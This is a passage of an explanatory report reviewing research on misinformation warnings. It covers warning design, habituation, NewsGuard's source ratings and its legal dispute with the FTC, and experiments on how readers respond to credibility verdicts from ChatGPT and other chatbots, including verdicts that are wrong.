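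After each warning, participants answered questions about whether they had understood it, which the researchers scored from −2 to 2. Among liberals, the bluntest design scored −1.94 and the clearest 1.41, but participants visited another source 85% and 87% of the time, respectively. Conservatives visited another source slightly more often after the least clear design (83%) than after the clearest (76%). The samples were small, and the results for liberals are compatible with the clearest design being anywhere from about 10 percentage points worse to 14 points better.

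Kaiser and colleagues suspect, but did not directly test, that full-page warnings worked mainly through friction, meaning that people found it easier to pick another result than to deal with the warning. In their review of how researchers evaluate warnings, Zubairu and colleagues describe disruption as something that makes users pause and reflect, but the students who left because they wrongly feared a virus did little of that reflection.

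If full-page warnings work mainly by adding friction, they should turn readers away from sound articles about as well as from misleading ones. The Deep Breath extension's detector did worse than guessing, but its full-page warnings might still have cut visits to the pages it flagged. A test that counted only those visits would then have made the extension look successful.

### Notices on real search pages

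*It's the Algorithm* (Kaiser and Mayer, 2023) reports a later field experiment, run with the search engine DuckDuckGo, that gives better evidence about notices people can ignore. It covered about 463,000 pages of results for searches about Russia and Ukraine, each with at least one link to a Russian state-affiliated site with a record of publishing false information. Some users saw a panel with facts about the invasion or a warning about censorship of Russian media, either above the results or beside them.

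None of the panels significantly reduced clicks on the Russian sites, and users clicked the panels' own links at most 0.27% of the time. This is a poor result for notices that people can scroll past, but a badge beside a headline might do better, because the panels applied to the whole page and didn't mark the offending link.

Moving the Russian sites down the list worked much better. In the stronger version, which lowered them by about eight places, the share of pages on which users clicked a Russian site fell from 5.84% to 2.90%. An extension could do something similar by moving or fading flagged headlines, but readers would then be less likely to see wrongly flagged headlines and notice the extension's mistakes.

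### Highlights, gauges and shields

Hinterreiter found that only three earlier studies had specifically tested visual indicators for media bias, and that highlighting biased phrases had the most consistent results. Most of the wider research compared a single design with no indicator, so it is hard to tell which design is best.

Hinterreiter therefore tested six designs on 214 Americans. The participants first read nine short statements about Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter, with one of the designs or none. They then clicked on the words they considered biased in six new statements about abortion, without any help. The table gives each design's average F1 score, measured against three researchers' own markings.

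| Design | What it showed | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.427 |
| Bar | Percentage of biased words | 0.430 |
| Political scale | Outlet's position from left to right | 0.446 |
| Sentiment bar | Shares of positive, negative and neutral sentiment | 0.474 |
| Trust shields | Zero to six shields, based on the outlet's politics and the share of biased words | 0.488 |
| Highlights | The biased words, marked in the text | 0.510 |
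| Gauge | Percentage of biased words, with zones for low, medium and high | 0.526 |

Only the highlights and the gauge made a statistically reliable difference. People who had seen highlights later found 37% of the biased words, compared with 25% in the group without an indicator. Of the words they marked, 82% were correct, compared with 77%. The gauge raised the share of biased words found to 38% but barely changed the share of marked words that were correct. It didn't clearly improve a separate measure of how well people told biased words from neutral ones, so it may mostly have encouraged them to mark more words.

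The bar and the gauge showed the same percentage, but the bar barely improved detection and made people rate the statements as less biased. Hinterreiter suggests that a bar filled to 30 or 50% looks reassuring when readers aren't told that 30% is a lot. By contrast, a bare BaitWatcher score of 0.9 looks more alarming than it should.

The trust shields did not reliably improve detection. Of all the groups, people who saw the shields reported the least trust in the statements and the least willingness to share them, which could mean that the shields made them suspicious in general. Politics mattered more than most of the designs, and both liberals and conservatives were worse at spotting biased words in statements that suited their own side.

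These results concern learning from an indicator and don't show which designs people would notice on a busy page. Each group also had only about 30 people. After adjustment for differences between participants, highlights raised F1 by 0.067 (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.12).

### How people stop seeing a warning

Each participant in Kaiser and colleagues' study saw two warnings. Someone who installs an extension will see hundreds and will probably respond to them less and less, which psychologists call habituation. In *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, the security expert Schneier quotes a brain-scan study in which activity in the visual centres dropped sharply after the second exposure to a warning.

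The best evidence on behaviour comes from *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018). For three weeks, 102 people chose, installed and rated three mobile apps each weekday from an app store that seemed unconnected to the researchers. They saw an average of 4.7 permission warnings a day. About a third concerned risky permissions, such as ones that threatened their privacy, and the researchers counted how often people cancelled those installations.

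At the start, people rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55% among those who always saw the same warning, but only to 76% among those whose warning changed its look each time, for example with a new colour, symbol or animation. Attention also recovered somewhat after a day without warnings, but not enough to make up for the decline.

Another possible explanation for the decline is that people who installed a risky app came to no harm, and so concluded that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that the group with changing warnings came to no harm either, yet kept heeding them much more often. Both causes probably contributed.

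Changing the design of a news extension's badge can help readers who have stopped noticing an accurate badge, but not those who sensibly ignore a badge because it is usually wrong. False alarms seem to weaken browser warnings too. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about faulty security certificates, which often result from a badly configured server rather than an attack. They clicked through the most common type most often and most quickly.

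### Fifty headlines a day at two false-alarm rates

Suppose a reader sees fifty headlines a day, one of which is misleading, and two versions of an extension each catch 90% of misleading headlines. One version wrongly flags 10% of sound headlines, about the rate estimated earlier for BaitWatcher, while the other wrongly flags 1%.

| | 10% of sound headlines flagged | 1% of sound headlines flagged |
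|---|---|---|
| Badges per day | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Share of badges that are correct | 16% | 65% |
| Days until the reader has seen 71 badges | 12 | 51 |
| Full-page warnings in four weeks, if the reader opens ten articles a day | 32 | 8 |
| Full-page warnings that are correct | 5 | 5 |

In Vance and colleagues' experiment, participants saw about 71 warnings each over three weeks. If readers got used to badges at the same rate, the first extension would lose much of its effect in under two weeks and the second in over seven weeks. The comparison is rough, because app users had to respond to each permission warning, whereas readers can ignore a badge. Someone using the second extension would also have more days without any warning, which should help their attention recover.

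A full-page warning appears only when the reader opens a flagged article, so it appears less often than a badge. But each one takes a few seconds and requires a decision. With the first extension, a reader would see 27 warnings on sound articles and five on misleading ones in four weeks. At that rate, many people would do what one student in Kaiser and colleagues' study predicted, and "probably turn it off in the settings".

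An extension could show a badge for moderately high scores and a full-page warning only for the very highest. Five of the students suggested something like this, with different warnings for different levels of severity. The full-page warnings would then be rarer and more often correct, but they would not appear on most misleading articles.

### What errors do to trust and patience

Some people distrust warnings before they install any warning tool. Seven of the 40 students said that earlier false alarms, or over-strict website filters on school and other networks, had made them distrust browser warnings. Eight said they would be more likely to obey a warning if they knew it came from Google. One student clicked through a warning because they believed Princeton University had flagged the site and didn't consider it a credible judge.

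*From TikTok to Telegram* (Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of errors in warnings. The 1,004 American participants saw 18 social media posts, half of them false, with either no warning or one of several kinds, including fact-checks, notes from other users and lists of suspicious features. The warnings were always right for some participants, but for others they missed three of the nine false posts and appeared on two of the nine true ones.

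When the warnings were always right, fact-checks and lists of suspicious features made false posts seem significantly less accurate. In the version with errors, this effect "disappeared completely", Hartwig said in an interview for *New study* (2026) from ATHENE, a German cybersecurity research centre. Six of the eight warnings in that version were still correct, a precision of 75%, which is better than either extension in the example above.

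The result may exaggerate how much trust people lost. In the flawed version, three false posts had no warning, and a message that the content was probably accurate replaced the list of suspicious features. This alone would raise the average rating of false posts, even if people trusted the warnings as much as before. Each of the experiment's 30 groups also had only about 33 people, so a smaller effect could have gone undetected. Horne and Nevo's finding that readers relied on mistaken labels also suggests that people often fail to recognise an error.

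Participants found the warnings more helpful and less annoying when they were always right. A pop-up that made people rate a post's accuracy before continuing annoyed them less than fact-checks and notes beside the post, even though it interrupted them, but they also found it less helpful. None of the interventions significantly reduced people's willingness to share false posts.

*Public support for misinformation interventions depends on perceived fairness, effectiveness, and intrusiveness* (2025) points out that social media platforms are unlikely to adopt measures their users dislike. Extension makers depend even more on users' approval, because people have to choose to install an extension and can remove it at any time. A full-page warning is effective but intrusive, and each false alarm makes it look less fair and less effective. A badge is less intrusive, so people may keep the extension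 installed for months after they have stopped looking at the badge.

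## NewsGuard's source ratings in a field experiment

Of the extensions described so far, only NewsGuard's has been tested in a randomised experiment during people's ordinary browsing. Aslett and colleagues found no average change in what people read, believed or trusted, although surveys had suggested that ratings of news sites work well. The ratings are also controversial, and since 2025 they have brought the company into conflict with the US government.

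### How NewsGuard scores a site

A journalist at NewsGuard examines a site and decides whether it meets each of nine criteria. There is no partial credit, so a site gets all the points for a criterion or none. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* gives the current weights:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Doesn't publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
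| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge, and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

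NewsGuard considers a site unreliable if it scores below 60. Readers see the advice "Proceed with Caution" for these sites, or "Proceed with Maximum Caution" if the score is below 40. Satire sites and platforms that mainly carry users' own posts, such as YouTube, get a description but no score.

The journalist also writes a "Nutrition Label", a page that explains the verdict on each criterion and gives examples. If a site seems likely to fail a criterion, NewsGuard asks the publisher for comment before publication and adds any reply to the label. At least one senior editor and the company's two chief executives review every label.

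Because of these weights, a site that fails only the headline criterion still scores 90, which NewsGuard calls "Generally Credible". A reader could therefore see a 90 beside an incongruent headline on a site that NewsGuard has judged to publish such headlines often.

A site that fails the two most heavily weighted criteria scores exactly 60, which still counts as reliable. In practice it would probably score below 60, because a site that leaves serious falsehoods uncorrected also fails the corrections criterion, which lowers its score to 47.5.

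A site can also score below 60 without publishing anything false. For example, a small local site would score 57.5 if it mixed news with opinion, hadn't published a correction in the past year, and didn't name its owner, editor or writers. A reader who sees only the score can't tell this site from one that invents stories but is open about who runs it.

### From a coloured shield to a number

During the 2020 experiment, NewsGuard's extension put a small shield beside links in search results and social media feeds. A green shield meant a score of 60 or more, red meant a score below 60, grey marked platforms, and gold marked satire. The toolbar also showed the shield for the site the reader had open.

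NewsGuard has since replaced the red and green shields with the score itself. Its *Note to Users* explains that the two colours hid differences between sites with the same colour, and that red had never meant "Do not read". The new icon separates a site with 59 points from one with 12, but readers have to work out what a number like 65 means, much as they do with BaitWatcher's score. Aslett and colleagues tested the coloured shields, so their results may not apply exactly to the current version.

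Pointing at the icon now opens a short summary with a link to the full label. The extension costs $4.95 a month after a two-week trial, up from $2.99 in 2020, but it is free to users of Microsoft's Edge browser, including on phones. NewsGuard had rated 12,765 websites by February 2026, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). At the time of the experiment, it had rated just over 5,000, of which more than 41% were red.

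Few people seem to seek the extension out. Mozilla's *NewsGuard* listing in the Firefox add-on store showed 1,539 users in August 2026. The count is a poor guide to the total because Firefox has a small share of the browser market and Edge users have free access. But it suggests that people who install such a tool on their own are unusual.

### The experiment of summer 2020

The polling company YouGov recruited American adults for two surveys, the first between 28 May and 9 June 2020 and the second between 19 and 30 June. The researchers first asked participants whether they would be willing to install a browser extension, then offered a randomly chosen group of them an incentive to install NewsGuard. The second survey was completed by 3,337 people. The researchers also had logs of the web pages visited by 968 participants, who had already agreed to share this data with YouGov.

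The logs gave five measures of each person's news reading: the average NewsGuard score of the sites visited, the number of visits to reliable sites, the number to unreliable sites, and the share of all news visits that went to each type. In the second survey, participants also rated ten widely circulated claims, six of them false. Five claims were about the Black Lives Matter movement and five were about COVID-19.

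On 1 July the extension stopped being free. People who didn't subscribe still saw shields, but the colours no longer reflected the ratings. The treatment therefore lasted three to four weeks, and the researchers tracked participants' browsing for almost two more weeks.

Offering people the extension had no detectable average effect on any of the five measures, either while it worked or afterwards. The researchers had hoped it would increase belief in true claims and trust in the media, and reduce belief in false claims, cynicism about politics, and hostility between supporters of the two parties.

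### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

The study's null results are informative because its design could detect small effects. Aslett and colleagues calculated that it had an 80% chance of detecting an intention-to-treat effect as small as 0.065 standard deviations for beliefs and attitudes, and 0.089 for browsing. By a common convention, anything below 0.2 is negligible.

These figures also show how uncertain the estimates are. A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times the standard error of the estimate, so the standard error for browsing was about 0.089 / 2.8 = 0.032, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.06 on either side of an estimate. All the browsing estimates were below 0.08, so their intervals would extend no higher than about 0.14. For belief in the ten claims, where the estimates were below 0.03, the intervals would extend no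 higher than about 0.08.

This is unusually precise for 968 people. If the researchers had only compared the averages of two equal groups, the standard error would have been about 0.064, and they could have reliably detected only effects of 0.18 or more. They increased the precision by adjusting for what they knew about each person beforehand, presumably including what the person had been reading.

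The limit applies only to the average effect. If the extension had improved the quality of the news read by one person in ten by half a standard deviation and done nothing for the rest, the average effect would have been 0.05 standard deviations, and the experiment would probably not have detected it.

### How many people installed the extension

The paper gives conflicting figures for how many people in the treatment group had the extension. According to the results section, 95% passed a check of their browser right after the offer, and 80% passed both that check and another in the last week. According to the methods section, 57% of those who completed the second survey had installed it, as had 53% of those who dropped out.

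These figures can't all be shares of the same people. The higher ones may count only people who clicked the link that checked their browser, while the lower ones count everyone who received the offer. But the main text doesn't explain the difference, and it describes the higher figures as shares of "respondents in the treatment group".

The choice matters for estimating the effect on people who actually had the extension. Dividing the smallest detectable intention-to-treat effects by each share gives:

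| Share of the treatment group with the extension | Smallest detectable effect on browsing | Smallest detectable effect on beliefs and attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 57% | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Even with the lowest share, the experiment would usually have detected an effect smaller than 0.2. The null result therefore holds whichever figure is right, though it is less convincing if 43% of the treatment group never installed the extension.

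### The tenth with the poorest news diets

Among the tenth of participants whose news had the lowest average score before the experiment, the extension did raise the average score of the sites they visited, by 5.4% while it was working and by 8.6% in the following two weeks. If their average had started at 70, which is only a guess, these would be gains of about 4 and 6 points.

Aslett and colleagues call this evidence "suggestive". They had registered their main analyses in advance, but they looked at this group only after those analyses had found nothing. They also tried wider groups, such as the bottom fifth, where a significant effect appeared only after 1 July. When researchers try many subgroups, some will show an effect by chance.

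The group was also small, at about 97 people (a tenth of 968), roughly half of whom received the offer. A few people who happened to visit one more good site than usual could have noticeably changed the average.

Oddly, the effect also grew after the shields stopped working. The researchers suggest that people had gradually learned which sites were reliable. They may be right, but with so few people, chance could easily produce the same pattern. A learning effect should also fade over the following months, but the browsing data ended on 13 July, too early to show whether it did.

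Aslett and colleagues describe these 97 people as the heaviest consumers of misinformation in their sample, which may give the wrong impression. Only 1.5% of the 968, about 15 people, had an average score below 60, so more than 80 of the 97 had a news diet that NewsGuard would call reliable on average. The finding may apply more to people who read middling sites than to devoted readers of fake news.

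The effect is still plausible. People who read more low-rated news have more to gain from a warning, and it would be surprising if the extension helped everyone equally. A larger experiment that specifically recruited such readers could settle the question. Aslett and colleagues recommend considering this approach, and say they instead chose a sample likely to install the extension.

### Why surveys find effects that browsing logs don't

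Ratings like NewsGuard's do work in questionnaires. In April 2018 the polling company Gallup and the Knight Foundation, which funds journalism, showed headlines to 2,010 American adults, some with a green or red mark for the source. Each participant rated 12 headlines, six of them false, according to Ritter's *Countering Misinformation With News Source Ratings*. A green mark made headlines seem more accurate and a red one made them seem less accurate (Knight Foundation, 2020).

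Both results can be right, because half of the headlines in that questionnaire were false, whereas most people in the field experiment rarely came across unreliable news. More than 65% of the 968 participants hadn't visited any unreliable sites in the two to three weeks before the experiment, so no extension could reduce their visits to such sites.

The participants also spent little time where the shields appear. The median time on Google's results pages was only a few seconds a day, and the average was 1.6 minutes. Many people go straight to one of the top results or open a news site they know. When they open a site directly, the shield appears in the toolbar after the page has opened.

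As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 people install the extension, and 350 of them would otherwise each open six articles on unreliable sites in three weeks, or 2,100 in all. A third of these visits, 700, start from a search result or a feed. If readers notice the shield on half of those 700 and then decide not to click a quarter of the time, the extension prevents about 88 of the 2,100 visits, or 4%.

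The extension then prevents about 88 visits, or 4% of the total, which is about one visit fewer for every eleven people. The overall effect is small even though each shield that a reader notices works nearly as well as the fact-check labels that cut belief by 27.6% in Martel and Rand's experiments.

Participants could install the extension only on desktop computers. This limit doesn't explain the null result for browsing, because the main analysis used only desktop data. But beliefs about COVID-19 also depend on news people see on their phones and on television, where the extension showed no ratings.

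Unlike fact-check labels, NewsGuard's shields rate publishers rather than individual claims, and nobody knows whether participants saw any of the ten claims next to a shield.

Participants probably learned little from the shields. CNN, Fox News and The Washington Post all had green shields in 2020, and most Americans already have an opinion about those outlets. The ratings are most useful for unfamiliar sites, but judging by the logs, most participants rarely visited unfamiliar sites with red ratings.

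### What NewsGuard's users told Gallup

Gallup also surveyed people who used NewsGuard's extension, again with support from the Knight Foundation. NewsGuard reports that 63% would be less likely to share stories from red-rated sites, and 56% would be more likely to share stories from green-rated ones. About 91% found the Nutrition Labels helpful, and 90% generally agreed with the ratings.

These answers don't contradict the field experiment. The 63% is a percentage of people, not a drop in sharing, and it would be accurate even if most of them came across a red-rated story once a year. People who chose to try a tool for judging news will also probably give answers that fit that choice.

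The 90% who agreed with the ratings may help to explain the null result, because readers have no reason to change what they read if a rating matches what they already think of a site. Participants in the field experiment seem to have been less enthusiastic than the users Gallup surveyed, since only 41% of those who installed the extension liked it "a little" or "a lot".

### Should one company grade the press?

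Critics object that a single private company shouldn't decide which news outlets deserve trust. The criteria leave a lot to NewsGuard's judgement, such as when misleading content reaches "a significant level" or when an outlet has picked its stories unfairly. Some conservative politicians and outlets say these judgements favour the left. Andrew Ferguson, now chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, claimed in December 2024 that NewsGuard seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass".

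NewsGuard replies that its ratings are better than leaving the job to governments, secret algorithms or partisan pressure groups. It publishes its criteria, the names of its analysts, its reasons and the publishers' replies, so anyone can check a rating. It also points out that it rates Fox News above MSNBC, and the conservative Daily Caller above the liberal Daily Kos.

The company picked those pairs itself, so they prove little, and independent research is better evidence. Researchers at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna found no bias against conservative outlets. They say small, very partisan sites tend to score badly because they lack editorial practices such as corrections and disclosure of ownership. They also cite a 2023 study by Lin and colleagues, which found that NewsGuard's ratings agree well with those of other organisations.

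This answers the charge that NewsGuard scores the same behaviour differently depending on an outlet's politics, but not the objection that its criteria favour established newsrooms, which have editors, lawyers and a corrections page. Agreement with other raters doesn't settle that objection either, since they may share NewsGuard's idea of good journalism.

The objection is stronger against NewsGuard's sale of ratings to advertisers than against its ratings for readers. Readers who disagree with a score can ignore it, and most people in the field experiment apparently made little use of the scores. But NewsGuard also sells its ratings to companies that want to keep their advertisements off unreliable sites, so a site with a low score may lose income even if no reader sees the score. Most of the legal fight concerns this business.

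### The dispute with the Federal Trade Commission

Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low rating, brought the first important lawsuit against NewsGuard, suing for defamation in 2023. A federal court in New York dismissed the case in March 2025, holding that the ratings were protected editorial opinion.

The government's case began with an accusation about advertising. In November 2024 Ferguson wrote on X that NewsGuard had led "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. On 20 May 2025, after he had become chairman, the FTC sent NewsGuard a 31-item demand for documents on its ratings, methods, finances, customers and correspondence since its founding in 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages but refused to provide some of the material, including the identities of its customers.

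In September 2025 the FTC approved the merger of two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic. One condition barred the merged company from steering advertising based on ratings of outlets' "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". The draft condition had mentioned only political or ideological viewpoints, and Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard score, had complained that this would still let Omnicom use NewsGuard.

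NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, arguing that the agency was punishing the company for its opinions in violation of the First Amendment and that the agency's demand for documents was far too broad. NewsGuard said its legal costs had approached 30% of its revenue from services to advertisers, and that a long-standing client had declined to renew because of "recent developments". The FTC called the accusations "untethered from both law and fact", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

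Ferguson gave the FTC's fullest answer in March 2026, in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. He wrote that the FTC was investigating whether advertisers and ad agencies had illegally agreed to use shared lists of unsuitable sites. He argued that the demand to NewsGuard couldn't be revenge for its ratings, because sixteen other organisations that hadn't published those ratings also had outstanding demands. He also noted that the FTC had narrowed its requests in January and that NewsGuard hadn't changed what it published.

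Competing companies that secretly agree to withhold advertising from an outlet could well be breaking competition law, so the FTC had a legitimate question. But an investigation of advertisers doesn't obviously require every document about how NewsGuard rates sites. The change in the Omnicom order also supports NewsGuard's account. The final wording describes NewsGuard's product almost exactly, and NewsGuard says that only Newsmax and groups Newsmax funds had asked for such a change.

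NewsGuard called the order a "blacklist", which is probably too strong. The FTC later made similar settlements with other agencies. Its *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Dentsu US, Inc* (2026) bars Dentsu from using third-party ratings of journalistic standards to choose where advertisements go, unless an advertiser expressly asks. The FTC told the court that these terms were "materially identical" to Omnicom's. Advertisers who want NewsGuard's ratings can therefore still have them, but agencies can no longer apply them by default.

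Dentsu admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement doesn't show that the agencies colluded. Havas later accepted a similar order, and the FTC says all six of the largest agencies are now under such orders.

The FTC withdrew its demand for documents on 16 April 2026, saying that the settlements had made it unnecessary. NewsGuard replied that the settlements had made its position worse, because more agencies now had to follow the same rule. Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused to temporarily block the FTC's actions, ruling that NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. She allowed the company to ask again, but it appealed immediately.

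None of the orders stops anyone from installing the browser extension. They could still affect it, because the same journalists produce the ratings for readers and advertisers, and NewsGuard may struggle to pay for as many ratings if agencies stop buying them. The appeal also depends on how much the company has lost. On 6 October 2026, a panel of appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about that harm, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

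## AI credibility verdicts and readers who follow them too far

A chatbot can judge a single headline in seconds, whereas NewsGuard's journalists rate whole publishers. People in survey experiments take the chatbot's verdicts seriously, often even when they are wrong, a tendency known as over-trust. The experiments measured belief, trust and stated willingness to share, but none recorded what people clicked on.

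### How closely ratings follow ChatGPT

In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger compared the four groups described earlier, who saw no signal, bias labels, inverted bias labels or ChatGPT's verdict. The bias labels came from Ground News, which classifies news coverage as left, centre or right. ChatGPT's verdict was "accurate", "somewhat accurate", "unverified" or "inaccurate". Each of the 1,000 participants rated 21 political headlines from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for how likely they were to share them. The headlines also carried random numbers of likes, shares and comments, which had no detectable effect on either rating.

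In the ChatGPT group, readers' accuracy ratings rose step by step from headlines marked "inaccurate" to those marked "accurate". This was true across the political spectrum, although liberals reacted more strongly than conservatives to a negative verdict. Ground News labels raised ratings when a headline suited the reader's politics, but readers tended to discount the labels when it didn't, and conservatives responded to them least.

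Every type of signal raised the average accuracy rating above the control group's, and Ground News raised it slightly more than ChatGPT did. These averages don't support the paper title's claim that AI signals outrank institutions. ChatGPT came first only for willingness to share. The title is right in a narrower sense, because ChatGPT's verdicts moved ratings up or down depending on the headline, while the Ground News labels raised them fairly uniformly.

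The two signals also give readers different information. A reader who learns that mostly right-leaning outlets covered a story still doesn't know whether it is true. ChatGPT's verdict was an answer to the same question the researchers asked next, so some participants may simply have repeated it. Even the inverted bias labels raised the average rating, which suggests that any official-looking label makes a headline seem a little more credible. Hoq and colleagues sorted the headlines by political leaning, not by whether they were true, so a higher average could reflect better or worse judgement.

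The paper's test statistics look overwhelming. For the effect of ChatGPT's four verdicts on accuracy ratings, the F statistic is 832, when a value of about 3 is usually enough for statistical significance. But the test counts about 5,000 ratings, which came from only about 240 people. Other tests in the paper count up to 21,000 ratings from the 1,000 participants. Some people rate everything generously and others rate everything harshly, so 21 ratings from one person contain less information than one rating from each of 21 people. A standard correction for comparisons between groups of people divides F by

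1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's ratings. If ρ were 0.2, the divisor would be 1 + 20 × 0.2 = 5. The F statistic for differences in average accuracy between types of feedback would fall from 8.8 to about 1.8, which is not significant. The one for sharing would fall from 30 to about 6 and remain significant. So the contest between Ground News and ChatGPT over average accuracy may well be a draw.

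The figure of 832 has another problem. The headlines ChatGPT marked "inaccurate" were apparently different from those it marked "accurate", so people might have found them less plausible anyway. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026), which appears to use the same data, compares 63 combinations of headline, political group and verdict. With 21 headlines and three groups, each headline must have had only one verdict.

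Comparing the same headlines with and without a verdict avoids this problem. Hoq and Weninger did this with 278 people who saw no signal and 244 who saw ChatGPT's verdicts. Seeing the verdicts explained only about 0.3% of the variation in accuracy ratings. That understates ChatGPT's influence, because verdicts that raise some ratings and lower others partly cancel out. The true influence is probably between what the two figures suggest.

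### What wrong verdicts do to belief

Researchers need to know which headlines are true to study what happens when the AI is wrong. For *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues recruited 2,159 Americans and showed them 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each set, one group saw only the headlines, one also saw ChatGPT's assessment, and one could click a button to reveal it. In 2024, at reviewers' request, the researchers added groups that saw fact-checks written by people.

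The assessments came from ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old. It judged 18 of the 20 false headlines to be false, but of the 20 true ones, it recognised only three, was unsure about 13 and called four false. The table gives the effect of always seeing its assessment, in percentage points.

| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
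| True | True | 3 | No reliable change | +11.1 |
| True | Unsure | 13 | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| True | False | 4 | −12.8 | No reliable change |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.1 | +9.8 |
| False | False | 18 | No reliable change | No reliable change |

ChatGPT's assessments reduced belief in the true headlines it called false and increased belief in the false headlines it was unsure about. Its 18 correct warnings had no reliable effect. Discernment fell by 4.5 points, though the confidence interval runs from a 10-point fall to a 1-point rise. The two harmful effects account for most of that fall. Belief dropped 12.8 points on four of the 20 true headlines, which lowers average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points. It rose 9.1 points on two of the 20 false headlines, which raises average belief in false headlines by about 0.9 points. That rise comes from only two headlines,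 so it may not hold for others.

The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. This doesn't show that people trust human fact-checkers more than AI, because the human checks gave a clear and correct verdict on all 40 headlines, while ChatGPT did so on only 21. The researchers also collected the human fact-check data a year later than the rest, when participants may have known more about the stories.

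When people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's assessment, about half opened it for nearly every headline and the rest for only a few. People who opened it for a false headline that ChatGPT had correctly called false were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who didn't open it. The assessment probably didn't cause this difference, since people may have looked up headlines they already believed and then ignored the answer. Readers could be just as selective with other tools they have to open themselves, such as BaitWatcher.

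ChatGPT 3.5 gave uncertain verdicts on so many true headlines partly because its training data didn't cover the events they described. DeVerna and colleagues call this the "breaking news problem" and suggest giving the model live search.

### Chatbots with live search

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, tested two chatbots that ran on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. One was set up to lean left and draw on left-leaning news outlets, and the other to lean right and draw on right-leaning ones. Both had to cite a fact-checking site if possible. The 705 American participants each rated how much they trusted eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale. They then asked a chatbot at least one question about each headline and rated it again.

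Both chatbots were far more accurate than ChatGPT 3.5 had been. The left-leaning one correctly judged 88 to 91% of true headlines and 90 to 91% of false ones. The right-leaning one correctly judged 80 to 86% of true headlines and 85 to 91% of false ones. Participants in the first study used both chatbots, and those in the second chose one. The table gives the average change in trust.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
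|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

In the first study, a wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust about as much (0.96) as a correct one raised it (0.93). Leaving aside headlines the chatbot called unverifiable, its verdicts would therefore raise average trust in true headlines if it was right about more than 51% of them. These chatbots were well above that level, and ChatGPT 3.5, at 15%, was far below it, which probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. He and colleagues also point out that their participants talked to a live chatbot, while those in the earlier experiment saw screenshots.

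The chatbot's politics mattered little. In both studies, people adjusted their trust in headlines even when they disagreed with the chatbot's politics, although in the second study 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The main exception was in the first study. When a true headline was politically distant from the reader, a chatbot that also seemed distant raised trust in the headline less than a moderate chatbot did.

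These figures probably overstate the chatbots' effect. No group rated the headlines a second time without using a chatbot, and people who have just read a long answer to their own question may feel they should change their rating. The chatbots' errors also weren't random. They presumably got the harder headlines wrong, and readers may have been less sure about those too. But in real use, a general-purpose chatbot without these instructions may be wrong more often.

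### Readers who treat a label about a picture as a verdict on the claim

Readers can also rely too much on a correct label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues studied labels that only indicate whether AI made an image. In April 2025 they showed 24 social-media-style posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Half the claims were true, and half the true claims and half the false ones had an AI-made image. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels, and one saw labels with mistakes on a third of the posts. Their finding about unlabelled images resembles the implied truth effect.

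Participants seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false. They correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI-made images when the image had a label, compared with 82.1% when it didn't. But they also became less likely to believe true claims with labelled images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, which suggests the labels didn't make them think harder. Their score fell from 0.47 to 0.41 on a scale where 0 means guessing, a drop that only just reached statistical significance.

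People relied on the labels despite mistakes in the labeling. Participants who saw some AI-made images without labels rejected fewer of the false claims paired with AI-made images and believed more of the true ones, as they would if they simply went by the labels. The results for wrongly labeled human-made images pointed the same way but weren't statistically reliable.

Participants also had trouble telling whether the labels were accurate. When asked, 67% of those who had seen only correct labels thought that some AI-made images had lacked a label, compared with 72% of those who had seen the flawed version. Similarly, 49% and 53% thought that some human-made images had been wrongly labeled. The questions invited suspicion, but if participants had noticed the errors, the two groups should have differed more.

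In five focus groups before the survey, many of the 18 participants said they would lose trust in the labels if the labels were wrong. People may mean this and still trust wrong labels, because they can lose trust only over mistakes they recognise.

### A reader who is right 70% of the time and a tool that is right 85% of the time

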